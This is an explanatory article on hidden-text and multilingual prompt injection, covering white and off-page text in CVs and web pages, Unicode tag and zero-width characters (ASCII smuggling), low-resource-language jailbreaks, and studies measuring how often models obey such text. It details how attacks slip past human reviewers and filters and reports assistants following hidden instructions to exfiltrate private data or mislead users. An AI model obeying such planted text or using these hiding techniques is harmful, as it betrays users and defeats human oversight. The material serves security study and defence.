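# Hidden-text and multilingual prompt injection: invisible characters, emoji and low-resource languages

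## What a model reads and what a person sees

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions its user or operator did not intend. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by continuing the text they receive. Companies have built them into search engines, email programs, web browsers and hiring software, where much of that text comes from strangers. In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, again ranked prompt injection first among risks to language-model applications, although recorded incidents are still relatively few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

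Graves (2026) observes in *Reverse CAPTCHA* that most research on prompt injection has dealt with instructions that a human reviewer could see. An attacker can also hide instructions by setting text in the background colour, using characters that have no visible shape, or attaching data to an emoji. Even a visible request can get past the safeguards if it is in a language in which developers barely taught the model to refuse.

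### One file, two paths

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruitment system that instructs a model to score a CV against the job's requirements, then gives it the CV. One candidate has added a hidden line telling the system to approve the application. The line could be white text on a white page.

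The CV is stored on disk as a long row of numbers, which software decodes into characters. Each character has a code point, the number that the Unicode standard assigns to it (a capital A is 65). The file also records the text's font, size, colour and position. The white line consists of ordinary letters with an unusual colour setting.

Many systems then use an extraction program to turn the PDF, web page or email into plain text for the model. The program typically keeps the words and drops the colours, so the candidate's white line looks like every other line of the CV. With web pages, it must also decide whether to keep comments, metadata and switched-off elements, which are in the source code but are never drawn by a browser. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) surveyed 1.2 billion web addresses and found about 70% of the injected instructions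 in these undrawn parts. The study also tested 13 models on pages in four formats. Compliance with the injected instructions peaked at 8%, among smaller models given plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure. Besides determining which words reach the model, extraction can remove clues to where on the page they came from.

Next, a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are often parts of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary, regardless of how the characters look. Graves points out that models work on tokens from the full Unicode input, while people see only what the screen displays. A character with no visible shape, such as one of the tag characters that mirror the Latin alphabet, still has a code point and can reach the model unless an earlier step removes it.

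The model generates its answer one token at a time. Given tokens t₁ to tₙ, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, P(tₙ₊₁ | t₁, …, tₙ). The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation.

The recruiter opens the same file in a PDF viewer or browser, which reads the formatting, works out where each letter goes and draws it on the screen. White letters on a white page match the background, and characters without a shape leave no mark. A recruiter who checks the CV sees the rendered page rather than the characters the model received, and normally nobody compares the two.

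Some systems send the model a picture of the page, so its input is closer to what a person sees, but the two can still differ. *Prompt injection*, a series of posts by Willison (2025), describes an image that looked like a blank white square but contained off-white lettering too faint for a person to notice. OpenAI's GPT-4V read the lettering and followed the instructions in it.

### Instructions and data in one stream

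Hidden text would do little harm if the model treated the whole CV as material to assess. But the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV arrive as one sequence, and nothing in the formula above assigns t₂₀ to the recruiter and t₉₀₀ to the candidate. Developers add markers that label each stretch of text by source, such as the user or an outside tool, and train models to give the labels different weight. These markers are tokens in the same sequence, though, and Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer a passage's source more from how it sounds than from its label.

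Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) compares the way LLMs mix data and commands to the old telephone network, which carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices. A person who could whistle the right tone could operate the switch. From the 1980s, a redesign using a standard called Signaling System 7 moved the commands to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working.

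In SQL injection, a similar attack on databases, somebody types database commands into a web form that expects a name or an address, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the typed text to the database separately from the command, so that the database never runs the text as a command. David C objects to the comparison because a language model has no place to separate instructions from data, since inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'". Training a model to favour its operator's instructions, or marking which passages are data, imposes a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has.

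Model developers are more hopeful about reducing the risk, though not about ending it. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) reports that extra training has made Google's Gemini better at ignoring instructions embedded in data and has lowered the success rate of attacks. The same post warns that the problem needs continuing work rather than a one-time fix. The two positions are compatible because training makes a model less likely to obey the line in the CV, while a parameterised query rules out the equivalent error altogether.

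### Direct and indirect injection

Willison coined the term prompt injection in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. His standard example is a translation program that puts a short instruction to translate before whatever the user types. A user who asks for a poem about pirates gets the poem instead of a translation. This is direct prompt injection, because the user supplies the unwanted instruction, and in this example it does little harm.

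In indirect prompt injection, the instruction sits in material that the model reads for a task, such as a web page, email or PDF, and the user may not know it is there. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user, but they pointed out that once an application fetches documents for its model, anyone who can get text into those documents can try to steer the model remotely, without access to the application. They listed the routes: pages that a search is likely to return, emails that an assistant will process, code that a programmer imports, and text that a user copies from a website and pastes into a chatbot.

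Their best-known tests used Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which then ran on GPT-4 and could read the page the user had open in the Edge browser. The researchers put instructions in HTML comments, which the browser does not display, on pages stored on their own machine. The chatbot followed the instructions, in most cases for the rest of the conversation. In one session it got a name from a user posing as a journalist, then tried to persuade the user to follow a link.

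The tests also showed a gap in Microsoft's safety filter, a separate program or model that checks inputs or outputs. The filter checked text typed into the chat box but not text from retrieved web pages. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak prompt, but the model complied when comparable text came from a web page.

These demonstrations, many of them on mock applications with prepared content, showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it would work. Results were weaker for GitHub Copilot, which suggests code, because injected comments lost much of their effect inside larger programs.

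### How jailbreaking differs

A jailbreak is a request worded to make a model comply when its safety training should make it refuse. After a model has learned language from a large body of text, safety training teaches it, among other things, to refuse harmful requests. This training changes the model itself, while a safety filter runs outside the model, so a developer can replace either without changing the other.

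People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, and this causes practical problems. Willison distinguishes them by whether an application has joined trusted text to untrusted text, which prompt injection requires. In particular cases, it also helps to ask who wrote the troublesome text, who could be harmed, and which safeguard failed.

When a chatbot answers a harmful question that a user asks in Zulu, as in a well-known 2023 experiment, the exchange is a jailbreak. The user wrote the text and wants the answer, and no third party has inserted anything into the conversation. Any harm falls on other people. The safeguard that failed is either the training that should have produced a refusal or the filter that should have caught the exchange. Calling it a jailbreak implies little about the user's motive, since a Zulu speaker who isn't trying to evade anything could ask the same question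 in the same words.

A web page can hide instructions in white text on a white background. Willison describes a real instance, which Kai Greshake and the security firm PromptArmor found in the writing assistant Writer. When a user asked for a summary of a page, hidden instructions on the page directed the assistant to send text from the user's private documents to an outside server. A stranger wrote the instructions, and the user was the victim. Refusal training did little to stop this because the instructions looked like a request about how to lay out the summary. The safeguard that failed was the separation between the user's request and the page's contents.

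A company that confuses jailbreaking with prompt injection can buy the wrong protection. Willison warns that a detector trained on jailbreaks may block a request for a napalm recipe but let through an email asking the assistant to forward the latest sales figures. The request for sales figures would be harmless if it came from the user, and the detector cannot identify its source from the wording.

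OWASP instead treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, SC Media reports. This has some logic, since both exploit a model's tendency to follow text. The categories do overlap. Many chat products state part of their safety rules in a hidden prompt that the operator places before the user's words, so a user who overrides those rules is carrying out a direct injection and a jailbreak at once. In Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, Sander Schulhoff says he changed his mind because of an online dispute over whether an invisible-text attack by the researcher Riley Goodside counted as prompt injection. The narrower definitions are more useful for hidden and multilingual text because they separate two failures that need different fixes.

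### Two gaps

With the white text, the human check fails first. The recruiter, or the user who asked for a summary, could have objected to the instruction but never saw it. Hiding the line doesn't make the model more likely to follow it, because the model would receive much the same tokens if the line were in bold black type. A filter that examines the extracted text may still find the line.

The Zulu question is visible to a person, but the safety training or the filter does not cover the language properly. This problem is worst for low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. Zulu has millions of speakers but is still a low-resource language. Developers have less material in such languages to teach a model to refuse or a filter to recognise what it should block.

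The visibility gap and the language gap are independent. The hidden line in the CV can be in plain English, and the Zulu question can be in large print. Better refusals in Zulu would not help a recruiter see white text, and a viewer that exposed every hidden character would not improve the model's response to the Zulu question. An attacker can also combine the two by hiding an instruction written in a language that the filter handles badly. The person then misses the instruction because it is hidden, and the filter misses it because of the language.

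*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, makes a related division in its catalogue of attacks found on live websites. It lists ways of embedding a prompt in a page separately from ways of wording it to get past safeguards, and notes that attackers use several methods together. However, it groups invisible characters with multilingual instructions because both help a prompt get past automated checks. A prompt's meaning can also be hidden from a person just by writing it in a language they can't read. Greshake and colleagues foresaw attackers persuading people to paste in such a prompt by promising a surprising answer. The person would see every character without knowing what the prompt told the model to do.

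## Text hidden by formatting

Some hidden text consists of normal characters that the document's formatting keeps a person from seeing. The white line in the CV is an example, and anyone who pastes it into a plain text editor can read it. Characters with no shape stay invisible even in the editor.

### Ways of hiding a line

Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, catalogues ways to hide text in PDF files and web pages, because he wanted a detector that would work on all of them. The most familiar is to match the text's colour to its background. This is usually white on white because most pages are white, but black text on a black web page is just as hard to see. Making the text fully transparent also hides it. The PDF format also has a drawing mode that gives letters neither fill nor outline. Text-recognition software uses this mode legitimately to lay invisible text over a scanned document, so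 that people can search it and copy from it.

Attackers can also make text so small that a reader sees nothing or mistakes it for a thin horizontal line. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows an instruction in roughly one-point type at the foot of a real résumé. Attackers often combine methods, for example by making the tiny text white as well.

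Other methods keep the text at its normal size and colour but hide it from view. A web page can place a paragraph thousands of pixels to the left of the screen. A PDF page has an outer boundary and a smaller area that viewers display, and text can lie outside either one. An author can also cover the text with a picture or clip its visible area to nothing.

Display settings are an even simpler way to hide text. One setting stops the browser from drawing an element and closes the gap, so the layout doesn't show that anything is missing. Another hides the element but leaves the gap. An author can also hide text in a PDF by switching off the layer it is on.

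A font can also hide text. Fonts match each character code to a shape, and an author can supply a font with the wrong matches. Murray, following an idea from Xiong and colleagues, made a font that displayed every letter as a blank. Software that reads the character codes still gets the text, and a check of its colour, size and position finds nothing unusual.

Finally, some fields never appear on the page, including comments left for programmers, image descriptions, structured data for search engines, and the headers that a server sends before a web page. Khodayari and colleagues found injected instructions in header fields that site owners had invented, such as X-AI and X-LLM. Although no styling hides these fields, they belong in this section because they contain ordinary characters that visitors don't see.

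### Why extraction keeps the text

A web page stores its words separately from most of the rules for their appearance, which are often in another file. An extractor usually just collects the words between the tags in the page's source. To detect that a paragraph is invisible, it would have to load the style rules, run the page's scripts and work out the layout, as a browser does. Few extractors do this, because it is slow and most uses of the text don't depend on its appearance.

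A PDF page resembles a list of drawing commands that choose a font, set a colour, move to a point and draw characters. A text extractor uses the character codes to recover the letters and the coordinates to put the words in order. It doesn't use the colour, so white text comes out the same as black. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, points out that people benefit from this separation of text from appearance whenever they search a document, copy a passage or use assistive technology. An extractor that discarded everything a viewer doesn't show would also discard the invisible text layer that makes scans searchable.

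Extractors differ in what they keep, however. Murray found that pdftotext, a widely used free program, skipped PDF layers that were switched off and text beyond the page's outer boundary. ChatGPT, which he tried in August 2025, could read both. A developer who checks a file with one tool therefore learns little about what another will pass to the model.

A model that receives only a screenshot cannot read letters that are off the page, covered, switched off or exactly the colour of the background. The picture has no text layer, and these letters leave no trace in its pixels. The model may still read faint text, as GPT-4V did with off-white lettering. Murray's character-recognition program could read letters that differed from a white background by a single step of brightness, which no person would notice. He had to blur low-contrast areas before the program missed what a person would miss.

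### From keywords to instructions

Hiding white text on a white page is a much older trick than language models. According to an August 2026 article in Search Engine Journal, site owners used it 25 years ago to hide popular search terms on their pages and climb the rankings. Google's spam policy still forbids it, and the policy's examples resemble prompt injection techniques: white text on white, text behind an image, text positioned off the screen, and text with a size or opacity of zero. By January 2023, Google was telling site owners that it ignored hidden text on a page, according to a headline in Search Engine Roundtable.

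Hidden keywords could affect only a page's place in search results, and their author had to guess which words the ranking formula rewarded. Hidden text aimed at a language model can be a plain English request for anything the surrounding application can do, such as sending an email. Murray traces the first demonstration with white text to March 2023, when the researcher Mark Riedl added some to his own web page and Microsoft's Bing chatbot then gave false information about him.

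Job applicants still pad their résumés with hidden text. Zhang and colleagues examined 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ, some dating back to 2019, and found deliberately hidden text in 2,030, or about 1%. In more than 90% of these, the hidden text contained no instruction and consisted of lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement. The rate was already between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, when few employers could have been using language models for screening. In the historical part of the data, it rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025.

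Zhang and colleagues count the hidden skill lists as prompt injection. If the term requires an instruction for the model to follow, the lists are closer to search spam, and only about 140 résumés qualify, or roughly one in 1,400, based on the study's percentages. Hidden keywords may still help an applicant more than hidden instructions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many screening systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education, a step that may drop a stray command but keep an extra skill. The data did not include hiring decisions, so it is unknown whether either kind of text got anyone an interview.

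### Three small tests

A hidden instruction has to get through extraction and then influence the model. Three small experiments show that these two steps can turn out very differently.

In September 2026 Adrian Saxton put a fake council page about bin collections online and asked the multi-agent system he runs at home about the bins. The page contained six instructions, which he had put in a comment, a block with its display switched off, white text, an image description, a one-pixel element and a visible note to AI assistants (Saxton, 2026, *Hidden prompts in web content*). The instructions were to write a file, run a command, create a task, email Saxton's configuration files to an outside address, start another agent and tell him that the £52 subscription was free.

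Four of the six instructions reached the model. One of these was the visible note, so three of the five hidden instructions got through. The extractor dropped the comment and the image description, which it didn't treat as page text. Not every system drops comments, since Bing Chat followed instructions in them in 2023.

Saxton asked his question from his phone, in a run configured like his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands and send email. Each time, the system gave the correct prices and days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and carried out none of them. He checked afterwards for new files, tasks, messages and agents, and found none. He does not rely on this result, because the next page will be worded differently. Instead, he uses a rule outside the model that blocks risky actions once the model has read a web page.

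For a test published in November 2026, Howard prepared two PDF versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical when displayed. Both showed five problems, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. The second version's text layer also contained a hidden sixth problem, a question about the AI system's provider and version, a request involving a cryptographic signature, and an instruction borrowed from *The Shining*. It also stored two of the visible questions in reverse order. Howard gave each version, in a fresh session, to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex and asked for a complete worked answer sheet.

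Both assistants solved the five problems and the challenge in the ordinary quiz. In the altered quiz, both also solved the sixth problem correctly. Neither carried out the signature request or the *Shining* instruction, or visibly answered the question about its identity. Claude noted that the extra problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and said it had included the problem for completeness. Codex solved the problem even though it said it treated embedded notes to AI as content rather than instructions.

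Howard considers this a failure because an outside document enlarged the task the user had assigned, but that is debatable. The user had asked for complete answers to the attached quiz, the sixth problem looked like part of it, and both assistants disclosed where they had found it. The test does show why a model trained to spot commands may miss other hidden text. The sixth problem, like a hidden list of skills, changed the material the model was working on without giving it any instructions about how to behave. Howard ran each assistant only once per version, so the four answer sheets cannot establish how often this happens, and he did not control how either product processed the PDF.

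*Too Easily Fooled?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared hidden with visible text directly, using PDF files that contained one or two trivial sums as multiple-choice or true-false questions. Some files had a line at the top, in either visible black or hidden white text, telling language models to skip the question and give a particular answer. On the single multiple-choice question, five of the answers the line named were wrong, and the table shows how many of those five each model gave.

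| Model | White text | Black text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 | 5 |
| o3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 3 |

GPT-4o followed the injected line whether it was black or white. When the line was black, DeepSeek-V3 followed it every time and DeepSeek-R1 followed it three times out of five, but both answered correctly when it was white. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not follow the line on this question but did follow black text on a true-false question. Gemini 2.5 Flash's results are hard to interpret because it got that true-false question wrong even when the file contained no injected line.

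Guo and colleagues conclude that the models with a reasoning mode (the last three in the table) resisted white text, but their DeepSeek results suggest that the text may never have reached the models. DeepSeek-V3, which has no reasoning mode, also ignored the white line, while DeepSeek-R1, which has one, followed the black line in three of the five cases. If the white line had reached DeepSeek-R1 as plain text, it should have looked the same as the black one. More probably, DeepSeek's PDF processing dropped the white text or read the page as an image, so neither model received the line. Guo and colleagues did not record what each service extracted, so their results cannot show whether a model resisted the white text or never received it.

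The researchers also gave the models screenshots of two of the files, and no model could see the white text. In another run, they added a sentence to the user's request telling the model to ignore any instructions in the PDF that favoured wrong answers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 then answered correctly whatever the text's colour, but the user knew what to warn against. Because the models date from 2024 and 2025 and the questions were few, the study is more useful for comparing the colours than for estimating rates.

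### What makes text hidden

Software can identify hidden text by measuring its styling, but this can also flag text that people can read. Zhang and colleagues treat type below four points as suspicious. Khodayari and colleagues count text as hidden when its contrast with the background falls below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that accessibility guidelines recommend for ordinary text. Plenty of pale grey type falls below that minimum but is still readable to most people. Khodayari and colleagues also count text outside the browser's visible window, which on a long page could include a paragraph that a visitor reaches by scrolling.

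Text for screen readers causes more trouble. These programs speak a page aloud to blind users, and designers often add a label for them that sighted visitors don't see, using the same off-screen or one-pixel styling as an attacker. Here the label is hidden from one visitor and perfectly available to another. The same holds for an attack: a screen reader generally speaks white text like any other, so a blind recruiter might hear the line in the CV that a sighted colleague misses. (Saxton's one-pixel element carried a further mark telling screen readers to skip it.)

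A collapsed menu can use the same setting that hid one of Saxton's instructions. *Hidden text and links*, a guide from the website-checking software maker squirrelscan, lists closed menus, dialogs and inactive tabs as legitimate uses because visitors can open them. The formatting of the hidden text does not distinguish these uses from others, so a checker has to establish whether the page has a button that reveals the text.

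Small print in a footer, by contrast, is visible, though hardly anybody reads it. A Search Engine Journal article describes an attempted injection in visible text at the end of a security blog's reference list. The sentence, in the same type as the references, told AI readers to recommend a book. Unit 42 lists plainly visible text as a separate delivery method, and its report opens with a visible directive asking AI agents not to follow the malicious examples it contains. Calling text hidden because people overlook it would make the term too broad, since it would also cover most terms and conditions.

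Google avoids these problems by looking at the purpose of the hidden text. Its policy defines the abuse as placing content on a page solely to manipulate search engines, in a way that visitors can't easily see, and it exempts collapsible sections, tooltips and text for screen readers. According to Lumar, John Mueller of Google also said in 2022 that hidden text becomes a problem when it is there to deceive. Zhang and colleagues needed a similar test when they reviewed 100 résumés that only one of their two detectors had flagged. They judged 40 to be harmless. These contained things like decorative lettering in the background colour and watermark fragments left by conversion software.

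Blame for hiding text in a document should depend on the text's purpose. In July 2026 a man representing himself in a Connecticut lawsuit filed a motion with tiny white text telling any AI model that handled it to agree with him. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* quotes the court's finding that the text was effectively invisible to a reader but ordinary text to a machine. The plaintiff said he was auditing the court's use of AI. Search Engine Journal reports that the judge sanctioned him in August and held that the attempt's failure did not excuse it. The judge did not need to show that any model had read the motion.

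Defining hidden text by its purpose, though, requires information that the file doesn't contain. The same white words could come from a cheat, a careless designer or a conversion program, and they would be equally invisible in each case. Murray's approach is better here. His program takes a block of extracted text, draws the same patch of the page as an image, runs character recognition on it, and treats any words missing from the recognized text as hidden. This definition doesn't depend on a particular trick, so it covers the blank font as well as the white line. Search researchers had earlier detected deceptive pages in a similar way, by comparing what a crawler received with what a visitor's browser showed.

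This defines hidden text by comparing two readings of the same file, but it doesn't specify whose view the second reading represents. Character recognition only approximates a human reader. It can miss deliberately small type that a person could enlarge, and a single image shows each menu only in the state in which the page loaded. A fair comparison would use what a person can find through ordinary use of the page with the tools they have. Under that comparison, styling usually causes the difference between the readings, and whether anyone has done wrong depends on intent. Even an unusual tool, such as paper, can help a person find the text. The Connecticut judge was working through printed filings, and two of them had noticeably more white space than the plaintiff's others.

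## Characters that have no visible form

Some Unicode characters take up no room, unlike white text, which takes up as much as black text and so left gaps in the Connecticut filings. Fonts draw nothing for these characters, so they stay hidden when somebody changes the text's colour or size or copies it into another program. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) uses such characters to help instructors catch students who paste an assignment into a chatbot and hand in the answer. An instructor can add them to the assignment without changing its visible text.

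### What the characters are for

Zero-width characters affect how software treats the text on either side. The zero-width space marks a point where a line may break, which is useful in Thai and Khmer because they don't put spaces between words. The zero-width joiner and non-joiner control whether neighbouring letters connect, and Persian and several Indian scripts need them for correct spelling. The joiner also combines emoji, so a single family emoji may consist of several emoji of people with joiners between them.

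Direction controls are used in text that mixes scripts. Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, but an English name or a number inside a Hebrew sentence runs from left to right. Software usually works out the order by itself, and a direction control corrects it when the software gets it wrong. Graves cites work by Boucher and Anderson, who used these controls to hide vulnerabilities in program code. Every letter was visible, but the code appeared on screen in a different order from the one the computer used.

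Tag characters are unusual because each one corresponds to a particular letter, digit or punctuation mark. A row of them can spell out an English sentence. A zero-width space doesn't stand for any letter, so writing with zero-width characters requires a code that the reader must know or work out. The same is true of variation selectors, invisible characters that adjust the look of the character before them.

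### From language labels to flags

The Unicode Consortium added the tag characters to its standard in version 3.1, in March 2001, according to the character reference site Compart. The Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters* explains that they were for labeling text within the text itself where no markup language was available. A program could put an invisible "fr" before a French passage, and other software could identify the language without displaying the label.

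Web pages and most other formats already had their own ways to record a language, and the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Frequently Asked Questions* now directs people to those. By version 5.1, released in 2008, the Consortium had deprecated the whole set of tag characters, discouraging their use but leaving them in the standard. It lifted the deprecation for nearly all of them in version 8.0, released in 2015, because emoji designers had found a use for them, according to Wikipedia's *Tags (Unicode block)*.

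Tag characters are used in emoji for regional flags. Cisco gives the example of the flag of England, which is encoded as a plain black flag, five tag characters that spell the region's code, and a closing tag. A phone that recognises the sequence draws the cross of St George, while an older phone draws only the black flag. Unicode's emoji standard expects software that doesn't know about tags to leave them invisible, which also makes them suitable for hiding a message.

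### More characters than letters

Defenders can find hidden characters by counting code points. In September 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a phishing campaign that split words such as "funding" with tag characters so that email filters would not recognise them. With one tag character inside, the seven-letter word has eight code points but looks the same. A program that lists the code points will find the extra one. The campaign did not target a language model, although Microsoft found it through its work on prompt injection.

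*Invisible text via Unicode tag characters*, an October 2024 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, gives a longer example. It links to a text file that appears to contain only a pair of square brackets. A script that prints the name of every character lists 14, because 12 tag characters between the brackets spell "Language Log".

Several readers who opened the file saw a row of accented letters and symbols instead, because their browsers had detected the wrong character encoding. Mark Liberman replied that he thought it would be safer if browsers always showed tag characters as gibberish. He also noticed that WordPress, which the blog runs on, seemed to remove them from posts.

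A high count of invisible characters does not prove that a text contains a hidden message. The English flag emoji, for example, has seven code points but displays as one picture. In Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills*, security researcher Johann Rehberger reports that he scanned two public collections of instruction files for AI agents in early 2026 and found invisible characters in both. They were mostly ordinary parts of emoji, with a few test cases for security scanners, and none spelled out a series of instructions.

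### Goodside's demonstration and Rehberger's reply

On 11 January 2024 Riley Goodside posted on Twitter a short text he had given ChatGPT. The visible part was harmless, but tag characters in the same text carried a second message, which ChatGPT followed by requesting a picture from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. Cisco reports that another user soon got a similar result with Twitter's chatbot, Grok.

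Goodside wrote the hidden message himself, but Cisco points out that a stranger could supply one. Many people copy prompts from websites and code repositories, and an invisible sentence in a shared prompt would end up in the chats of everyone who pasted it.

Rehberger followed up three days later, in Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool*, by showing that models could also write such text. He set up a customised version of ChatGPT that repeated a user's message in tag characters between the words START and END. The screen showed nothing between the two words, but a decoder recovered the message. (ASCII is the old standard for basic Latin characters that the tags mirror, and researchers have called the technique ASCII smuggling ever since.)

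Invisible output creates a different risk from invisible input. An assistant that can read someone's email could hide private details as invisible characters in a reply that looks normal, and the person might copy or forward it. Rehberger pointed out that this undermines the common safeguard of having a human check the text before anything happens.

He later showed how this could work in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. A prompt injected through an email made Copilot write personal information in tag characters inside a link, which would send the data to the attacker if the user clicked it. The prompt included an example of text in tag characters to help Copilot produce more, according to Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by late August 2024, Language Log notes, citing The Hacker News.

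### Why a model may read tags as letters

The tokeniser is part of the explanation. Its vocabulary cannot include every rare character, so many tokenisers break an unfamiliar character into the bytes that a computer uses to store it. A commenter at Language Log listed these bytes for the file with the two brackets. Each tag character takes up four bytes. The first two are the same throughout and the last changes with the letter, so the model can still distinguish the hidden letters if the tokeniser passes on all four bytes.

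Cisco credits the researcher Rich Harang with tracing the effect to the tokeniser. In Cisco's description, the tokeniser splits each tag character into a tag and the original letter, and the model then attends only to the letter. This is too simple, because the list of bytes shows that the last byte of an invisible L differs from the byte for an ordinary L, so the model still has to connect the two.

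How models learn the connection is conjecture. Rehberger supposed in 2024 that their training data had contained tag characters, but he did not examine the data. A model might also decode the pattern on the spot as a simple substitution code. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* reports that some models could already decode invisible text by reasoning alone in 2025.

Tokenising the invisible characters does not seem to be enough for a model to interpret them. In Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf*, Rehberger found that SWE-1, a model in the programming tool Windsurf, seemed to detect the characters but could not interpret them as instructions. *Ascii Smuggling*, part of the documentation for garak, a program that tests models for weaknesses, likewise treats it as normal that some models decode the text and others do not.

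### The Reverse CAPTCHA experiment

Goodside and Rehberger showed that models can follow invisible text, but they did not measure how often. Graves measured this with 30 trivia questions, each containing an invisible instruction to give a specific wrong answer. He counted a model as complying only if it gave the hidden answer and left out the correct one.

He hid the instructions in two ways. One used an invisible tag character for each letter. The other used two zero-width characters as the 0 and 1 of a binary code, with eight digits for each letter, so a 12-character instruction became 96 invisible characters.

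Graves also varied how much help the model received in the system prompt, the operator's instructions that come before the user's message. At the first level, the model got no help. At the second, the prompt stated that certain code points were present and contained a hidden instruction. At the third, it gave complete decoding rules. The fourth kept those rules, but the hidden text also told the model to ignore all its previous instructions. Each question had nine versions, including a control with nothing hidden in it, for a total of 270 cases.

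Five models answered the questions, usually three times each, both with and without a tool for running Python code. This produced 8,308 answers. The table gives compliance rates across all hint levels. The last two columns combine the runs with and without the tool.

| Model | Without tool | With tool | Zero-width code | Tag characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
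| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

Compliance depended heavily on the help models received, which the averages don't show. With neither a hint nor the tool, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time. With the tool alone, compliance ranged from 0% to 11%. With both, Claude Opus 4 followed instructions written in tag characters every time, and GPT-5.2 followed those in zero-width code about 70% of the time. Compliant models typically wrote a few lines of Python to convert the characters, which is much easier than recognising them unaided.

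An attacker who controls only a web page or an email cannot write the system prompt. Graves therefore uses the results without hints to measure how readily a model follows hidden text unaided, and uses those with hints to check whether it can decode the text at all. But he mentions some systems in which an attacker could supply a hint, such as those that load tool descriptions written by outsiders.

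Even the high rates are open to interpretation. If the operator's own prompt announces a hidden instruction and explains how to decode it, a model could reasonably conclude that the operator wants it decoded. Claude Opus 4's 100% rate shows that it could read the tags, but is weaker evidence that a stranger could have hijacked it.

GPT-5.2 almost never complied with instructions hidden in tag characters, even though it could run Python and had full decoding rules. It handled the more cumbersome zero-width code well. Graves suspects the cause is a difference between the companies' tokenisers. The result would be the same if OpenAI had removed the tags before they reached the model, much as DeepSeek's PDF processing may have dropped the white text. Rehberger wrote in *Sneaky Bits* that a few unnamed companies had fixed the problem in their APIs, the interfaces through which programs send text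 to a model.

Graves also compared harmless hidden instructions with aggressive ones. With the aggressive ones, compliance fell from 32.0% to 23.9% for Claude Opus 4 and from 11.8% to 6.1% for GPT-5.2, but rose from 43.7% to 59.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. He suggests that commanding language may have made Sonnet more obedient. The comparison is uneven because the aggressive instructions always came with full decoding rules, while a third of the harmless ones came with no hint. This extra help could explain Sonnet's rise but not the drop in the other two models, so the case that those two resisted the wording is stronger than the figures alone suggest.

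The automatic grading was imprecise. The models scored between 62% and 90% on control questions with no hidden text, and Graves attributes the lost points partly to the grading program misreading wordy answers. This error is too small to explain a rise from 0.8% to 49.2%, but it makes differences of a few points unreliable.

Graves found near-zero rates without hints, whereas Rehberger says that many models follow tag characters without being told how. Their methods differed. Graves placed a short, plain instruction in a trivia question and counted every failure. Rehberger adjusted his prompts until they worked, often on agents with tools, and acknowledged that models do not always pick up the hidden text. Graves also tested no Google models, and most reports of models following tags without a hint concern Google's Gemini.

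### FireTail's report and Google's answer

In September 2025 Viktor Markopoulos of the security company FireTail tested six assistants with tag characters. Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek followed the hidden text, while ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Claude appeared to strip it out, according to Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini*. In the simplest test, the visible message asked Gemini for five random words, but Gemini followed a hidden instruction to print "FireTail" instead.

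In a more serious test, Markopoulos sent a Google Calendar invitation whose visible title was "Meeting". When the recipient asked Gemini about it, Gemini read the title as "Meeting. It is optional." He could also make Gemini report a false organiser, description and link. He writes in *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, under the name vict0ni, that the recipient did not have to accept the invitation first. These were demonstrations without real victims, and he did not publish a success rate.

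FireTail told Google about the attack on 18 September, and Google replied that it would take no action. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports that Google, in a statement FireTail passed on to the press, said the attack "can only result in social engineering" (deceiving a person rather than breaking into a system) and that a change "would not make our users less prone to such attacks". FireTail then published its findings, arguing that the display quirk becomes a danger to companies when an assistant has access to email and calendars.

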